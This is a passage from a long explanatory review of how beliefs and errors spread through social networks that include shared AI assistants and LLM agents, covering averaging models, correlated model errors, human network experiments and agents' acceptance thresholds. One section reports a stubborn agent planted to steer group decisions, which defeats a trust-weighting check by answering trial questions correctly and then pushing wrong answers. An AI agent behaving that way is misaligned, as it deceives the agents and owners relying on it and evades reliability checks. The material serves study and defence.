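| Ida alone | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Jan and Kit only | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The assistant reduces the error if it gives Ida less weight than the network already does, and increases the error if it gives her more. A slow assistant keeps its first answer for longer, which increases both the benefit of good training data and the harm from bad data. The assistant can also overcorrect. With ρ = 0.9 and no weight on Ida, the consensus ends up as far below 0.33 as it would be above 0.33 without an assistant.

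Acemoglu and colleagues consider a designer who can't tailor the training weights to the network because they don't know all of it. The model divides the population into a majority and a minority, and people can be more likely to have contacts in their own group. The designer has to choose how much weight the majority gets in training without knowing how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the assistant. The main theorem gives a limit on updating speed. If ρ is below some threshold, practically no choice of weights improves learning in every case the designer has to allow for, while above the threshold a range of choices does.

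A fast assistant copies whatever people believe at the moment. In a segregated network, those beliefs already give the majority too much influence. A majority twice as large as the minority should have two thirds of the influence, but its share approaches four fifths as the groups separate. The assistant feeds this distortion back to people, who treat it as new information. If both groups rely on the assistant equally and this majority gets more than four fifths of the training weight, learning always gets worse, and the harm grows with segregation. Favouring the minority in training isn't a safe remedy, because when people rely on the assistant only lightly, this helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

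The theorem shows that a fast assistant comes without a guarantee, but not that it does harm in a typical network. The guarantee would have to hold for every level of reliance between none and total, and for a very wide range of segregation. When the majority is twice as large as the minority, that range extends to networks where contacts within a group are more than 40 times as likely as contacts across groups. Nobody in the model receives new evidence after the start, so slow updating has no disadvantage. A real assistant that updated slowly would keep repeating advice that doctors had since withdrawn.

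### One global assistant or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues then consider two topics, one on which only the majority has first-hand evidence and one on which only the minority does. The correct answer to both is 1, and the beliefs of people without evidence start at 0. The table shows an example in which the majority is twice as large as the minority, contacts within a group are four times as likely as contacts across groups, β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5.

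| System | Consensus on the majority's topic | Consensus on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One global assistant, training on the majority | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| One global assistant, training on the minority | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Two local assistants, each training on the informed group | 0.86 | 0.57 |

A global assistant can improve learning on one topic only by worsening it on the other. The two local assistants improve learning on both topics compared with having no assistant, at every updating speed. Replacing them with a global assistant worsens learning on at least one topic. These results hold generally in the model, which also assumes that each group relies on the assistant for its own topic more than the other group does.

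This result depends on the model's definition of "global", which requires the assistant to use the same training weights for every topic. Each local assistant trains only on the group that knows the answer. A single product that relied on pharmacists for medicines and on residents for local roads would therefore count as a set of local assistants. The practical lesson is to match the training data to the topic, whoever runs the system. The result also assumes that the group is well informed. A local assistant trained on a beetroot-juice forum would make that forum's error more influential.

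### Ten assistants that count as two

Asking several assistants seems a natural safeguard, but it works only as far as they make different mistakes. Suppose Chloe averages the answers of *n* assistants that are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. If one assistant's error has variance σ², the error of the average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Independent sources would give σ²/*n*. The *n* assistants are therefore worth

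*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ten assistants with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred count as just under 2, and no number of them can exceed 1/*r*, which is 2. Two friends with independent evidence of the same quality would tell Chloe more than all hundred.

If two assistants each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors are independent, the second will be wrong on 10% of the questions the first gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, this rises to 55%, so the second will confirm a false answer from the first more often than not.

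Measurements in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) suggest that models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies do. Four language models distorted the strength of beliefs that agents passed on in conversation, and the pattern depended on the company. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, exaggerated beliefs in both directions. Meta's Llama 4 Scout shifted all beliefs downwards, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated mainly on the negative side. Averaging several copies of one model would not remove its distortion, but averaging models from different companies could cancel some of it. These measurements cover how strongly models express beliefs, so they don't give a value of *r* for factual mistakes. That value probably varies by subject, since a falsehood that appears on many web pages can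 mislead models from every company.

### How much filtering a network needs

Bos and Bosi also have an AI system that trains on its users, but they track the size of errors instead of beliefs. In each round, checking and forgetting remove a share δ of the errors in circulation. Resharing multiplies the errors that people pass to each other by a factor *G*. A share μ of what people read comes from AI, and a regulator or company filters out a share κ of the AI's error before anyone sees it. The AI then trains partly on the average error in society. Errors die out if

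(1 − δ)[*G*(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1,

so the minimum filtering is

κ* = 1 − [1 − *G*(1 − δ)(1 − μ)]/[(1 − δ)μ].

Suppose people catch 10% of errors per round and resharing multiplies the rest by 1.3. Without AI, errors would grow by 17% per round. If AI supplies 20% of what people read, its filter has to remove 64% of the errors in AI content to stop that growth. If AI supplies half, the filter only has to remove 8%, because AI content replaces much of the resharing that drives the growth.

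Bos and Bosi emphasise the opposite, concluding that more use of AI calls for more filtering when the network would be stable without it. The formula rises with μ in such networks but stays below zero, so they need no filtering. In this model, AI never turns a network that corrects its own errors into one where errors grow without limit. The AI passes on the average error in its training data without enlarging it, so the growth has to come from resharing. An AI that exaggerated those errors could produce a different result.

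Filtering still helps in a stable network. Society's long-run error is 73% of the AI's if the AI has a constant error and doesn't retrain, people catch 10% of errors, resharing adds nothing (*G* = 1), and AI supplies 30% of what people read. A filter that halves the AI's error therefore halves society's too.

When people mostly listen to others like themselves, mistakes last longer within a group, but the minimum filtering needed for long-run stability stays the same. When everyone else listens to a small core, the core's errors dominate, and a limited amount of filtering achieves more if it is applied to the core than if it is spread equally across everyone.

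### One agent that never gives way

People in a DeGroot network always move their beliefs at least partly toward those of their contacts. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect a single agent can have on a network if it never changes its belief. The paper uses a model published in 1990 by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, in which each agent combines its current belief and its contacts' beliefs with its initial belief. The weight on the initial belief is the agent's stubbornness.

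If the other agents have no stubbornness, a single agent that never changes its position eventually brings everyone connected to it to that position. It needs no special reputation. A low trust weight slows this process but doesn't stop it, because nothing pulls the others back toward their initial positions.

If the other agents also hold on to some of their initial beliefs, the stubborn agent influences the group's final beliefs but no longer fully determines them. Suppose there are six agents, and each of the other five settles on a belief that gives 20% of the weight to its initial belief and 80% to the average of its contacts' beliefs. The stubborn agent's position then makes up 83% of the group's final average if it is at the centre of a star, where the others communicate only through it. Its share is 54% if everyone talks to everyone and 40% if it is at the edge of a star. As the network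 grows, the last two shares shrink towards zero, but the share at the centre stays near 80%, so adding honest participants does little to protect the group from a stubborn agent at the centre.

A shared assistant comes close to being such a hub if it rarely updates. With ρ = 1 in the three-person example, it would never change its first answer, and Ida, Jan and Kit would all come to accept that answer. If it had trained on all three equally, they would settle on 0.33, the efficient answer. Stubbornness gives a pharmacist the same extra influence as a crank, so it amplifies error only if the stubborn party is further from the truth than the group would have been.

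Abedini and colleagues tested the theory on groups of six AI agents discussing multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent in each group had instructions to defend a wrong answer. On questions that the group got right without it, this agent turned 65% of the other agents from a correct answer to a wrong one when it was at the centre of a star network. The figure was 33% when everyone talked to everyone and 24% when the agent was at the edge. These averages across six language models follow the order the theory predicts.

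The Friedkin–Johnsen equations also explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs. When Abedini and colleagues fitted them to only the first rounds, they still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds. This is a good fit for such a simple model, but the prompts told agents how readily to change their minds and how persuasive to be, so the results are weaker evidence about agents without such instructions.

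In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini explains that a company in an open network could set up its agent to steer a joint decision without hacking any other agent. The theory suggests giving such an agent a lower trust weight. In one test, the system's owner based the weights on how well agents had answered ten trial questions. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, this cut the stubborn agent's success rate from 9% to 2%. But when the agent answered the trial questions correctly and then pushed wrong answers, its success rate rose to 95%. Random checks during the discussion cut it to 15%.

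### When fewer connections help

In all of these models, people have their evidence at the start. In another family of models, they keep collecting evidence, and their beliefs determine what they collect. *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread*, by O'Connor and Weatherall, describes a version in which doctors choose between two treatments, A and B, and B is better. Each doctor uses the treatment that currently looks better, records how often it works and shares the results with contacts. Everyone updates correctly on the results they see, but bad luck can still make B look worse to everyone. They then all stop using B, so no new results can correct the mistake.

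The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in simulations that sparsely connected groups settle on the better treatment more reliably than densely connected ones. Everyone in a dense network sees the same misleading results at the same time, whereas some doctors in a sparse network miss them, keep using the better treatment, and eventually produce the evidence that brings the others back to it.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in 2017 that wide sharing does damage only in some settings of the model, where the truth is hard to find. For example, suppose treatment A works for half of all patients and a doctor tries treatment B on ten. If B works for 51% of patients, the doctor will see four or fewer successes about 35% of the time, which would make B look worse than A. Misleading results are then common, and sharing them widely can do damage. If B works for 80%, this happens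 less than 1% of the time, so there is little reason to limit sharing.

A shared assistant that collected every user's experience and reported the total to all of them would make a network as dense as possible. This should help with claims that are easy to check, such as whether a shop is open. It is riskier for a treatment with a small benefit, because a few unlucky early results could lead everyone to stop trying it at once. An assistant could reduce that risk by reporting how few cases a result is based on.

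Stubborn people can help a group learn. O'Connor and Weatherall cite work by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2011) in which irrationally stubborn members made a group more successful because they kept testing different plausible theories and shared what they learned. Abedini and colleagues' agents that defended an answer no matter what produced no new evidence, and that difference probably matters more than stubbornness itself.

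### What depends on naive averaging

The three-person example ends differently if Ida, Jan and Kit reason carefully and know who listens to whom. In the first round, Ida hears that both of the others start at 0 and moves to 0.33. In the second round, Jan and Kit recognise that her new belief already includes everyone's evidence and adopt it. They reach the efficient answer without an assistant, and they would ignore an assistant if they knew it had trained on Ida alone. The learning gap exists because people count Ida's opinion again each time it comes back to them, directly or through the assistant.

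Few people could reason this way in practice, since they would have to know what their friends' friends think and whose beliefs an assistant learned from. Even a careful person can't correct for training weights that a company keeps secret. The result of Acemoglu and colleagues depends on naive averaging in theory, but people who aren't naive could make similar mistakes because they don't know the network. Publishing where an assistant's answers come from would help careful users, but not those who simply average.

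Herding occurs in these models even though everyone reasons perfectly, because people see others' choices without the evidence behind them. The Zollman effect doesn't require naivety either, since the doctors update correctly and fail only because they stop testing whichever treatment looks worse. Correlated errors also reduce the available information however well the listener reasons. A listener who knows the correlation still has the equivalent of only 1.8 independent sources, but won't be as confident as if there were ten.

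The conclusion that a single stubborn agent can pull a whole group to its view is the one that depends most on the assumed learning rule. Careful listeners would limit the damage by counting a repeated argument only once. Anchoring to one's initial view also limits it, and takes no sophistication. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, populations that simply averaged opinions turned an uneven distortion in their language model into a confident consensus on the wrong answer, while populations of the same models that stayed anchored to their initial views moved only slightly. Abedini and colleagues also cite a finding that plain DeGroot averaging describes groups of AI agents poorly. However, anchored agents that start with a false belief hold on to it just as firmly when somebody corrects them.

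The guarantee of consensus also depends on trust weights staying fixed. In a 2018 model by O'Connor and Weatherall, people placed less trust in evidence from those who disagreed with them. Groups often split into camps that stopped influencing each other, even though everyone was still collecting real evidence. If people treat an assistant the same way, those who most need its correction would be the first to stop listening to it.

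## Experiments with people connected in networks

Researchers who model a network have to assume how people respond to their contacts. They can also run an experiment, in which they build a network, assign real people to places in it at random and watch what they do. If two networks differ only in who is connected to whom, any difference in the outcome beyond chance must come from the connections.

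### Joining a health forum

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) recruited 1,528 people through health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants couldn't write to their buddies. When a buddy registered for a new health forum, participants got an email inviting them to register too. Nobody outside the experiment knew of the forum, so these emails were the only encouragement to join.

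Centola ran six trials, each with a pair of networks of 98 to 144 people. In one network of each pair, a person's buddies were often buddies of each other. In the other, Centola rewired the links at random, which removed most of this clustering but left everyone with the same number of buddies. The first invitations came from one randomly chosen node in each network, and each trial ran for three weeks. On average, 54% of people registered in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. Registrations spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks.

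An invitation from a second buddy made people more likely to register, and a third had a smaller additional effect. People who registered after several invitations also used the forum more. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation ever came back, compared with over 30% after two and 40% after three. Centola attributes this to social reinforcement. But the experiment didn't assign the number of invitations at random, and people who sign up at the first invitation may be more impulsive.

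The result supports the theory of wide bridges, but not its strictest form, in which everyone needs two sources before joining. If that were true, a single first node could not have recruited anybody, yet more than a third of people in the random networks joined. The design also favoured clustering, because each new member triggered only one email to each buddy and had no further influence.

Centola measured whether people joined a forum, not whether they believed a claim. Joining took almost no effort, so it resembles forwarding the beetroot message more than giving up blood-pressure tablets. Centola expects more demanding health behaviours to need more reinforcement and therefore to depend even more on clustering, but the experiment didn't test this. For some behaviours, the shape of the network hardly matters. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*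 (Suri and Watts, 2011), groups of 24 people decided how much to contribute to a common good. Average contributions did not differ significantly between five networks that ranged from separate cliques to a random network.

### Coordinated bots on Twitter

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, tested on Twitter whether people respond to the number of messages or the number of sources. Students at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 automated accounts that posed as people from the San Francisco area. By November 2014 these bots had about 25,000 followers, many of whom followed several bots. The bots then promoted eight new hashtags together. Most encouraged something healthy or cheerful, such as getting a flu shot, and one spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco.

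The team recorded retweets and fitted two models to them. In the simple model, every tweet a person sees has the same chance of producing a retweet. In the complex model, the chance depends on how many different bots a person has seen tweeting the hashtag, and it rises most steeply around a threshold. The team didn't know which tweets the followers had seen, so both models include a probability of seeing any given tweet, and the team tried a range of values for it. The complex model fitted better at every value, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The simple model predicted too few retweets after a few exposures and too many after many exposures.

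One team controlled all 39 accounts, so followers who treated them as separate sources were counting one source many times. *Twitter Bots for Good* (Dawson, 2017) quotes Emilio Ferrara, a member of the team, who thinks several synchronised bots would spread public-health messages more effectively than one account with many followers. Someone could use the same method to spread a false health claim.

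The experiment is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Centola's because the team didn't randomly assign how many bots each person followed. People who readily follow back unknown accounts may also retweet more readily. Visibility could also explain part of the result. In *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, Hodas and Lerman (2014) compared Twitter with the news-sharing site Digg and found that a message's position on the screen strongly affected whether people passed it on. Once they accounted for this, the response to repeated exposure was much simpler, and the likelihood of sharing rose steadily with each exposure. Mønsted and colleagues gave every tweet the same chance of being visible, so their comparison can't rule out that hashtags from several bots were harder to miss. Retweets also reveal little about belief. Someone may have retweeted the Banksy rumour as a joke, and the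 other seven hashtags hardly made a factual claim.

### Guessing in groups

Researchers can measure a group's error directly when a question has a right answer. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked groups of 40 people to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Participants first answered alone. Then, in each of two rounds, they saw their contacts' average estimate and revised their own. They earned more money for more accurate answers.

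In 13 groups everyone had four contacts, and in another 13 one randomly chosen person was the only contact of the other 39. Eight more groups revised their answers without seeing anybody else's. In the groups with four contacts each, the average person's error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average by 10%. The group's average improved in 12 of these 13 groups. In the groups without contact, the group's average didn't change significantly. Becker (2018), a dissertation with the same title, gives the results in detail.

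Simple DeGroot averaging with equal influence doesn't explain this improvement, because it leaves the group's average unchanged. People whose first estimates were more accurate changed them less than others did, even when their contacts disagreed with them just as much. They therefore influenced others more than others influenced them. Groups in which this pattern was stronger improved more, with a correlation of 0.71. An assistant that persuaded accurate people as easily as inaccurate ones would remove this advantage.

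In the groups with a central member, the other 39 people also saw a number labeled on the screen as the average of their contacts' guesses. The number was the central member's guess alone, but they had no way to know this, or that the central member was, on average, no more accurate than they were.

Most revised estimates in the experiment fell between a person's own estimate and their contacts' average. In the first round, these revisions covered a little over a third of that distance. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the group's average is 90. If the central member says 70 and everyone moves that fraction of the way toward it, the group's average falls to about 83. If the central member says 120, it rises to about 101. Both of the central member's estimates are further from the truth than the group's average, but the error at 120 happens to offset the group's own.

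In the experiment, the error of the group's average fell by 43% when the central member's guess pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. Across all questions, the average did not reliably improve. Putting the best guesser in the centre would hardly have helped, because people who did well on one type of question were barely more likely to do well on another.

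A shared assistant with expertise would be a better hub than a random participant, but the group would still follow it when it is wrong.

Even a randomly chosen central member can improve a group's estimate if a few people make wild guesses. Suppose seven of eight people think a jar contains about 500 sweets, which is roughly right, and one says 20,000. Their average is about 2,900, but a randomly chosen central member has a seven in eight chance of pulling the group towards 500. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that more centralised influence reduced errors when a few first estimates were extremely high and increased them when the estimates followed a bell curve. They classed any exchange between people as more centralised than none,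 so the analysis partly compares influence with no influence. The advantage probably doesn't extend to yes-or-no claims, such as whether beetroot juice works, because confidence in a claim can't exceed 100%.

### Bots in a colouring game

Groups can also get stuck when everyone makes a sensible choice based on what they can see. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, studied this with 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 nodes. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could change colour at any time, but saw only the colours of direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to ensure that no two neighbours had the same colour, and players' pay depended on how quickly they did it.

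In 180 of the networks, bots took three of the 20 nodes. They normally chose the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours, but some picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis placed them at the three nodes with the most neighbours, at the three with the fewest, or at three random nodes. This made nine combinations of randomness and position, each tested in 20 networks.

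Groups without bots solved the problem in 20 of 30 networks, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with bots that had 10% randomness and sat at the best-connected nodes solved it in 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position differed significantly from the groups without bots. A difference as large as the significant one would arise by chance in about one comparison in 67, and making nine comparisons raises the likelihood of a chance finding, so the result needs some caution, although an overall test did find differences between the conditions. In a further experiment, 340 people who knew they were playing with bots solved the problem about as quickly as those who didn't know.

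Randomness can help resolve clashes. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Whatever colour either of them chooses, it clashes with a neighbour. One of the other neighbours has to change colour first, but a neighbour without a clash has no reason to do so. A bot that sometimes changes colour at random can break the deadlock. At the best-connected nodes, bots without randomness reduced the number of clashes but made the deadlocks last longer, while bots with 30% randomness shortened the deadlocks but created more clashes. Bots with 10% randomness reduced both the number of clashes and the length of the deadlocks.

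The bots also changed how people played. When bots in the centre of the network made 10% of their choices at random, well-connected players experimented more and players at the edge experimented less. Deadlocks became shorter, even between people with no neighbouring bot. The effect was greatest in networks with few possible solutions. These bots knew only their neighbours' colours, but they helped about as much as fixing three central nodes at colours from a known solution.

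The result doesn't mean that an assistant should give random answers. In the colouring game, several solutions are equally good, players can see a clash immediately, and a bad choice wastes only a few seconds. If a shared assistant answered one medical question in ten at random, its users might believe those answers and never discover the mistakes.

Departing from a local consensus may still improve beliefs if it reveals or produces evidence, as it would have for Banerjee's diners and the doctors in Zollman's simulations. An assistant could do the same by mentioning a neglected alternative and the evidence for it.

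### Agents that steer cooperation

Shirado and Christakis changed the position of their bots but always used three. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems to steer cooperation*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) examine how many agents a network should have, using a mathematical model with simulated people. They place the agents at random, except in supplementary simulations where they try placing them at hubs, and describe the choice of positions as an open problem.

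Each simulated person either cooperates, giving up something to provide a larger benefit to their neighbours, or defects and contributes nothing. People occasionally copy a neighbour and tend to choose one who is doing well. Agents never change their strategy. Neutral agents don't affect anyone's payoff, while tit-for-tat agents reward cooperators and give defectors nothing.

If each node has *k* contacts and cooperation brings a benefit *b* at a cost *c*, cooperation becomes more common than defection in the long run when the share of tit-for-tat agents exceeds

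((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

With four contacts and a benefit 3.5 times the cost, this is about 5%. Neutral agents must make up about 17% of the network to have the same effect. They help by separating cooperators from the defectors who exploit them. In simulations with this ratio of benefit to cost, cooperation peaked when neutral agents made up 40% to 50% of the network. Above that share, they also separated cooperators from each other, and cooperation declined.

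Little of this carries over to beliefs. The simulated people copy success, but a false belief can look successful for a long time. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a friend who replaces their tablets with beetroot juice may seem well for years. Cooperation is also always the desired outcome in the model, whereas an agent in a trust network would first have to work out which claims are true. The closest equivalent to a neutral agent is an assistant that passes nothing on. It would break up clusters of people with a correct belief as readily as clusters with a false one.

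Experiments with people suggest that agents can also influence a group by changing who interacts with whom. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes a game in which 1,024 people in 64 networks could contribute to a common good. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60% to 79% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners. An assistant that suggests whom to ask or which chat to join could similarly change how a claim spreads without making any claims itself. However, the experiment measured cooperation, so the effect of such suggestions on false beliefs is unknown.

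### Strangers, small stakes and simple bots

Centola, Becker and colleagues, and Shirado and Christakis assigned people at random so that they could attribute differences to the network or the bots rather than to the kinds of people involved. To get this control, they worked with strangers. The colouring game lasted at most five minutes and the guessing experiment about a quarter of an hour, and even Centola's three weeks gave people no chance to learn which buddy was reliable. Ana's friends have had years to learn when to believe her. That experience could protect them if they discount her opinions on medicine, or expose them to false beliefs if they trust her on everything because they like her. Centola expects close relationships to strengthen the effect of clustering, since people in tightly connected groups also tend to be similar and fond of each other.

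The stakes were also low in the guessing experiment, where an exact answer earned $2.50. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023) came closer to serious decisions in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, in which 2,941 practising clinicians judged diagnoses and treatments in 84 group trials. Sharing information in structured networks reduced their errors. But the patients existed only in written case descriptions, so following a colleague's bad advice could not harm anyone.

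None of the bots could hold a conversation. The Twitter accounts mostly recycled other people's posts, and the bots in the colouring game could only change colour. An AI assistant can explain its answer, reply to objections and try, in a private chat, to talk someone out of a false belief. Almaatouq and colleagues point out that talkative or persuasive people can gain extra influence in a discussion even when everyone has the same number of contacts. A fluent AI agent with only two or three contacts could therefore influence a group far more than one would expect from its position in the network.

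## Tests of how readily AI agents accept what their contacts say

Unlike the bots in these experiments, a personal agent that reads its owner's messages has to decide whether to believe them. If agents accept a claim from one source where people need two, a claim that would otherwise die out can reach almost everybody. Researchers can measure how readily a language model accepts claims more precisely than they can measure it in people, because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times without its earlier answers affecting later ones.

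### Measuring a response curve

In the basic test, researchers tell a model that *m* of its *k* contacts accept a claim and ask whether it accepts the claim too. The model must answer in one word, such as "yes" or "no". Researchers repeat the question in fresh sessions at each value of *m* from 0 to *k*, and the share of "yes" answers at each value estimates the probability of acceptance. These probabilities form the response curve, and the threshold is the point where the curve crosses 50%. If a model accepts a claim 30% of the time when three contacts believe it and 70% of the time when four do, its threshold is 3.5 contacts.

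With 200 repetitions, the standard error of each point is at most 3.5 percentage points. If a model's inner workings are open, researchers can skip the repetition and read the probabilities of the two answers directly.

A response curve depends on both the model and the prompt, and the prompts in these tests contain very little information. A personal agent in real use would see who made a claim and what reasons they gave, and it might look the claim up. An agent in a test usually sees only how many contacts make the claim and has no room to reason in its answer. The curves therefore mostly show how much that number alone affects whether an agent accepts a claim.

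### Thresholds compared with people's

In a study published in *npj Complexity* in November 2026, Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues gave five language models the same kinds of choices that people had faced in two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people judged energy policies and saw what share of others supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their acquaintances already used. Compared with people, the models generally needed to see fewer others make a choice before they made it too, according to a report on the study in the Russian newspaper Век, *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026).

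The team then simulated how such choices spread through 18 networks based on real friendships among American teenagers, gradually raising the share of AI agents. Across 155,520 runs, adoption rose with the share of agents, and even a fairly small share raised it above the level for people alone. Threshold models predict this, because lower thresholds bring a network closer to Watts's condition for a global cascade. The preprint, *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025), had likewise found that AI agents tended to have lower thresholds than people, and that choices spread faster and further when agents were present.

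Neither choice had a right answer. A messaging app becomes more useful as more friends join, so it makes sense to follow them, but a model that does so readily may be harder to convince about blood-pressure tablets. The simulations also calculated the spread from measured thresholds, and no AI agent talked to a person.

### Plausible claims and reliable sources

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) tested belief using forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. The answer can't be in a model's training data, and the researchers could make the claim less plausible by raising the forecast temperature from 22°C to 35°C or 45°C. They told each agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and that the others had not yet given a view. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral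 7B.

The response curves were S-shaped. The probability of acceptance was low when few peers believed the claim, rose steeply around the threshold and then levelled off, as expected in a complex contagion. Mistral's thresholds were 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The prompt probably helped produce this shape, because it described the agent as a reasonable person who tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, unless it is clearly false.

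The agents also trusted some sources more than others. Qwen accepted a plausible forecast from three professional meteorologists but needed 9.4 peers when they were known for spreading rumours. Mistral almost never accepted anything from the rumour-spreaders. Agents like these could help a trust network by letting the pharmacist's reply through on her word alone and holding back the beetroot claim. But the prompt told them which peers were reliable. In a group chat they would have to find out for themselves, and anyone can claim to be an expert. When the peers were traffic authorities, agents became more willing to accept even the implausible claim that the next morning's commute into Boston would take 24 hours.

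Banerjee and Moghaddas also varied the agent's personality, which had the strongest effect. Qwen accepted even an implausible temperature from a single peer when its prompt described it as trusting and socially attuned. When the prompt called it cautious or highly sceptical, it accepted no forecast, not even a plausible one that all ten peers believed. Only agents with personalities between these extremes took plausibility into account.

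A company could therefore make its assistant immune to rumours with a sentence or two in the prompt, but this would make it equally immune to corrections. Telling an agent about a source's track record is more selective, because it leaves the agent open to good sources if the information is true. In Mistral, changing one such statement moved the threshold by up to 8.9 peers.

The effects of plausibility, source and personality were mostly additive. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested all 27 combinations of three levels of each, and a simple sum of the three effects accounted for 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. Someone who wants to spread an implausible claim can therefore compensate with a more impressive source.

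### Spread through groups of agents

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents in networks where each had six contacts on average. About 12% of the agents believed from the start that it would be 36°C the next day. At each step, every undecided agent learned what share of its contacts believed the forecast, expressed as a number out of ten. It then accepted the forecast with the probability that the model gave for that number.

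On clustered rings, 67% of the agents believed the forecast at the end, compared with 43% on random networks. The figures for Mistral were 83% and 65%, and a similar test with commuting times gave 62% and 48%. The difference is an average over 100 runs on each kind of network, and individual runs varied widely. In randomly chosen pairs of one clustered run and one random-network run from the main test, the claim spread further in the clustered run about 68% of the time, counting ties as half.

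This agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that clustering helps a claim spread when agents almost never accept it from one contact but nearly always accept it from several. The result also depends on the claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas ran the comparison at a temperature where the claim sometimes took over the network and sometimes failed. More plausible forecasts spread almost everywhere and much less plausible ones hardly spread, so clustering could make little difference to either.

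### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

In these simulations, an agent with three believing contacts out of six received the same prompt as an agent with five out of ten. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show that treating equal proportions alike can be badly misleading. They asked Mistral 7B whether it would share four political posts: two on migration, one on defunding the police and one on gun rights. They measured separate response curves for agents with different numbers of contacts, from one to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

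When two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, even though the proportion of contacts was the same. The table shows how many contacts had to share a post before the agent became more likely than not to share it.

| Number of contacts | Share needed | Approximate number needed |
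|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

As these agents' contacts increase, the share of contacts needed to convince them falls but the number rises. This weakens one of the protections in Watts's model, where a hub is hard to convince because it needs the same share of its contacts as everybody else. With a fixed threshold of 30%, a hub with 152 contacts would need 46 of them to convince it, but in this test it needed 18 at most.

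Repeated exposure makes sharing more likely still, because an agent that declines gets another chance whenever one more contact shares the post. If *f*(*m*) is the probability of sharing when *m* contacts have done so, the probability that an agent has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

1 − (1 − *f*(1))(1 − *f*(2)) … (1 − *f*(*m*)).

An agent with a 10% chance of accepting a claim at each of five exposures has a 41% chance of accepting it at least once. This assumes that the agent doesn't remember rejecting the claim before, which was true here but may not be true of a personal agent.

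Baumann and Starnini next let Mistral make every decision in networks of 1,000 agents. Separate response curves for each number of contacts predicted the resulting cascades well, but a single curve averaged over all numbers of contacts did not. In networks with large hubs, the averaged curve predicted that a tiny number of first sharers would be enough to reach most agents, whereas the actual cascades needed about 6% to 15% of the agents to start. In a sparse network, it underestimated how readily agents would share the gun-rights post. Agents with three contacts shared that post 82% of the time after one contact had done so, but the averaged curve gave only 45%, and so missed a cascade that could grow from under 2% of the agents to about 73%.

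A company that tests its agent with ten contacts therefore can't assume the result applies to a user with 200. It would also need to test different kinds of content, since none of the other three posts had more than a 23% chance of being shared after one of three contacts had shared it.

The prompt described the agent as a social media user that "tries to maximize engagement". A widely shared post serves that purpose whether or not it is true, so an agent instructed to be accurate might respond quite differently. The question also combined supporting a post with resharing it, and the posts expressed political demands, which can't be true or false. The figures may not carry over to medical claims, but the agent's responses depended on the number of contacts, which is a good reason to test for the same effect there.

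### Following the majority

Group size had a different effect when agents chose between two rival options. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent a list of all the other agents and the option each supported. The options had meaningless names such as "k" and "z", and the prompt didn't ask for agreement. If *d* is the share supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, the probability of choosing the first was close to

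½[1 + tanh(*β**d*)].

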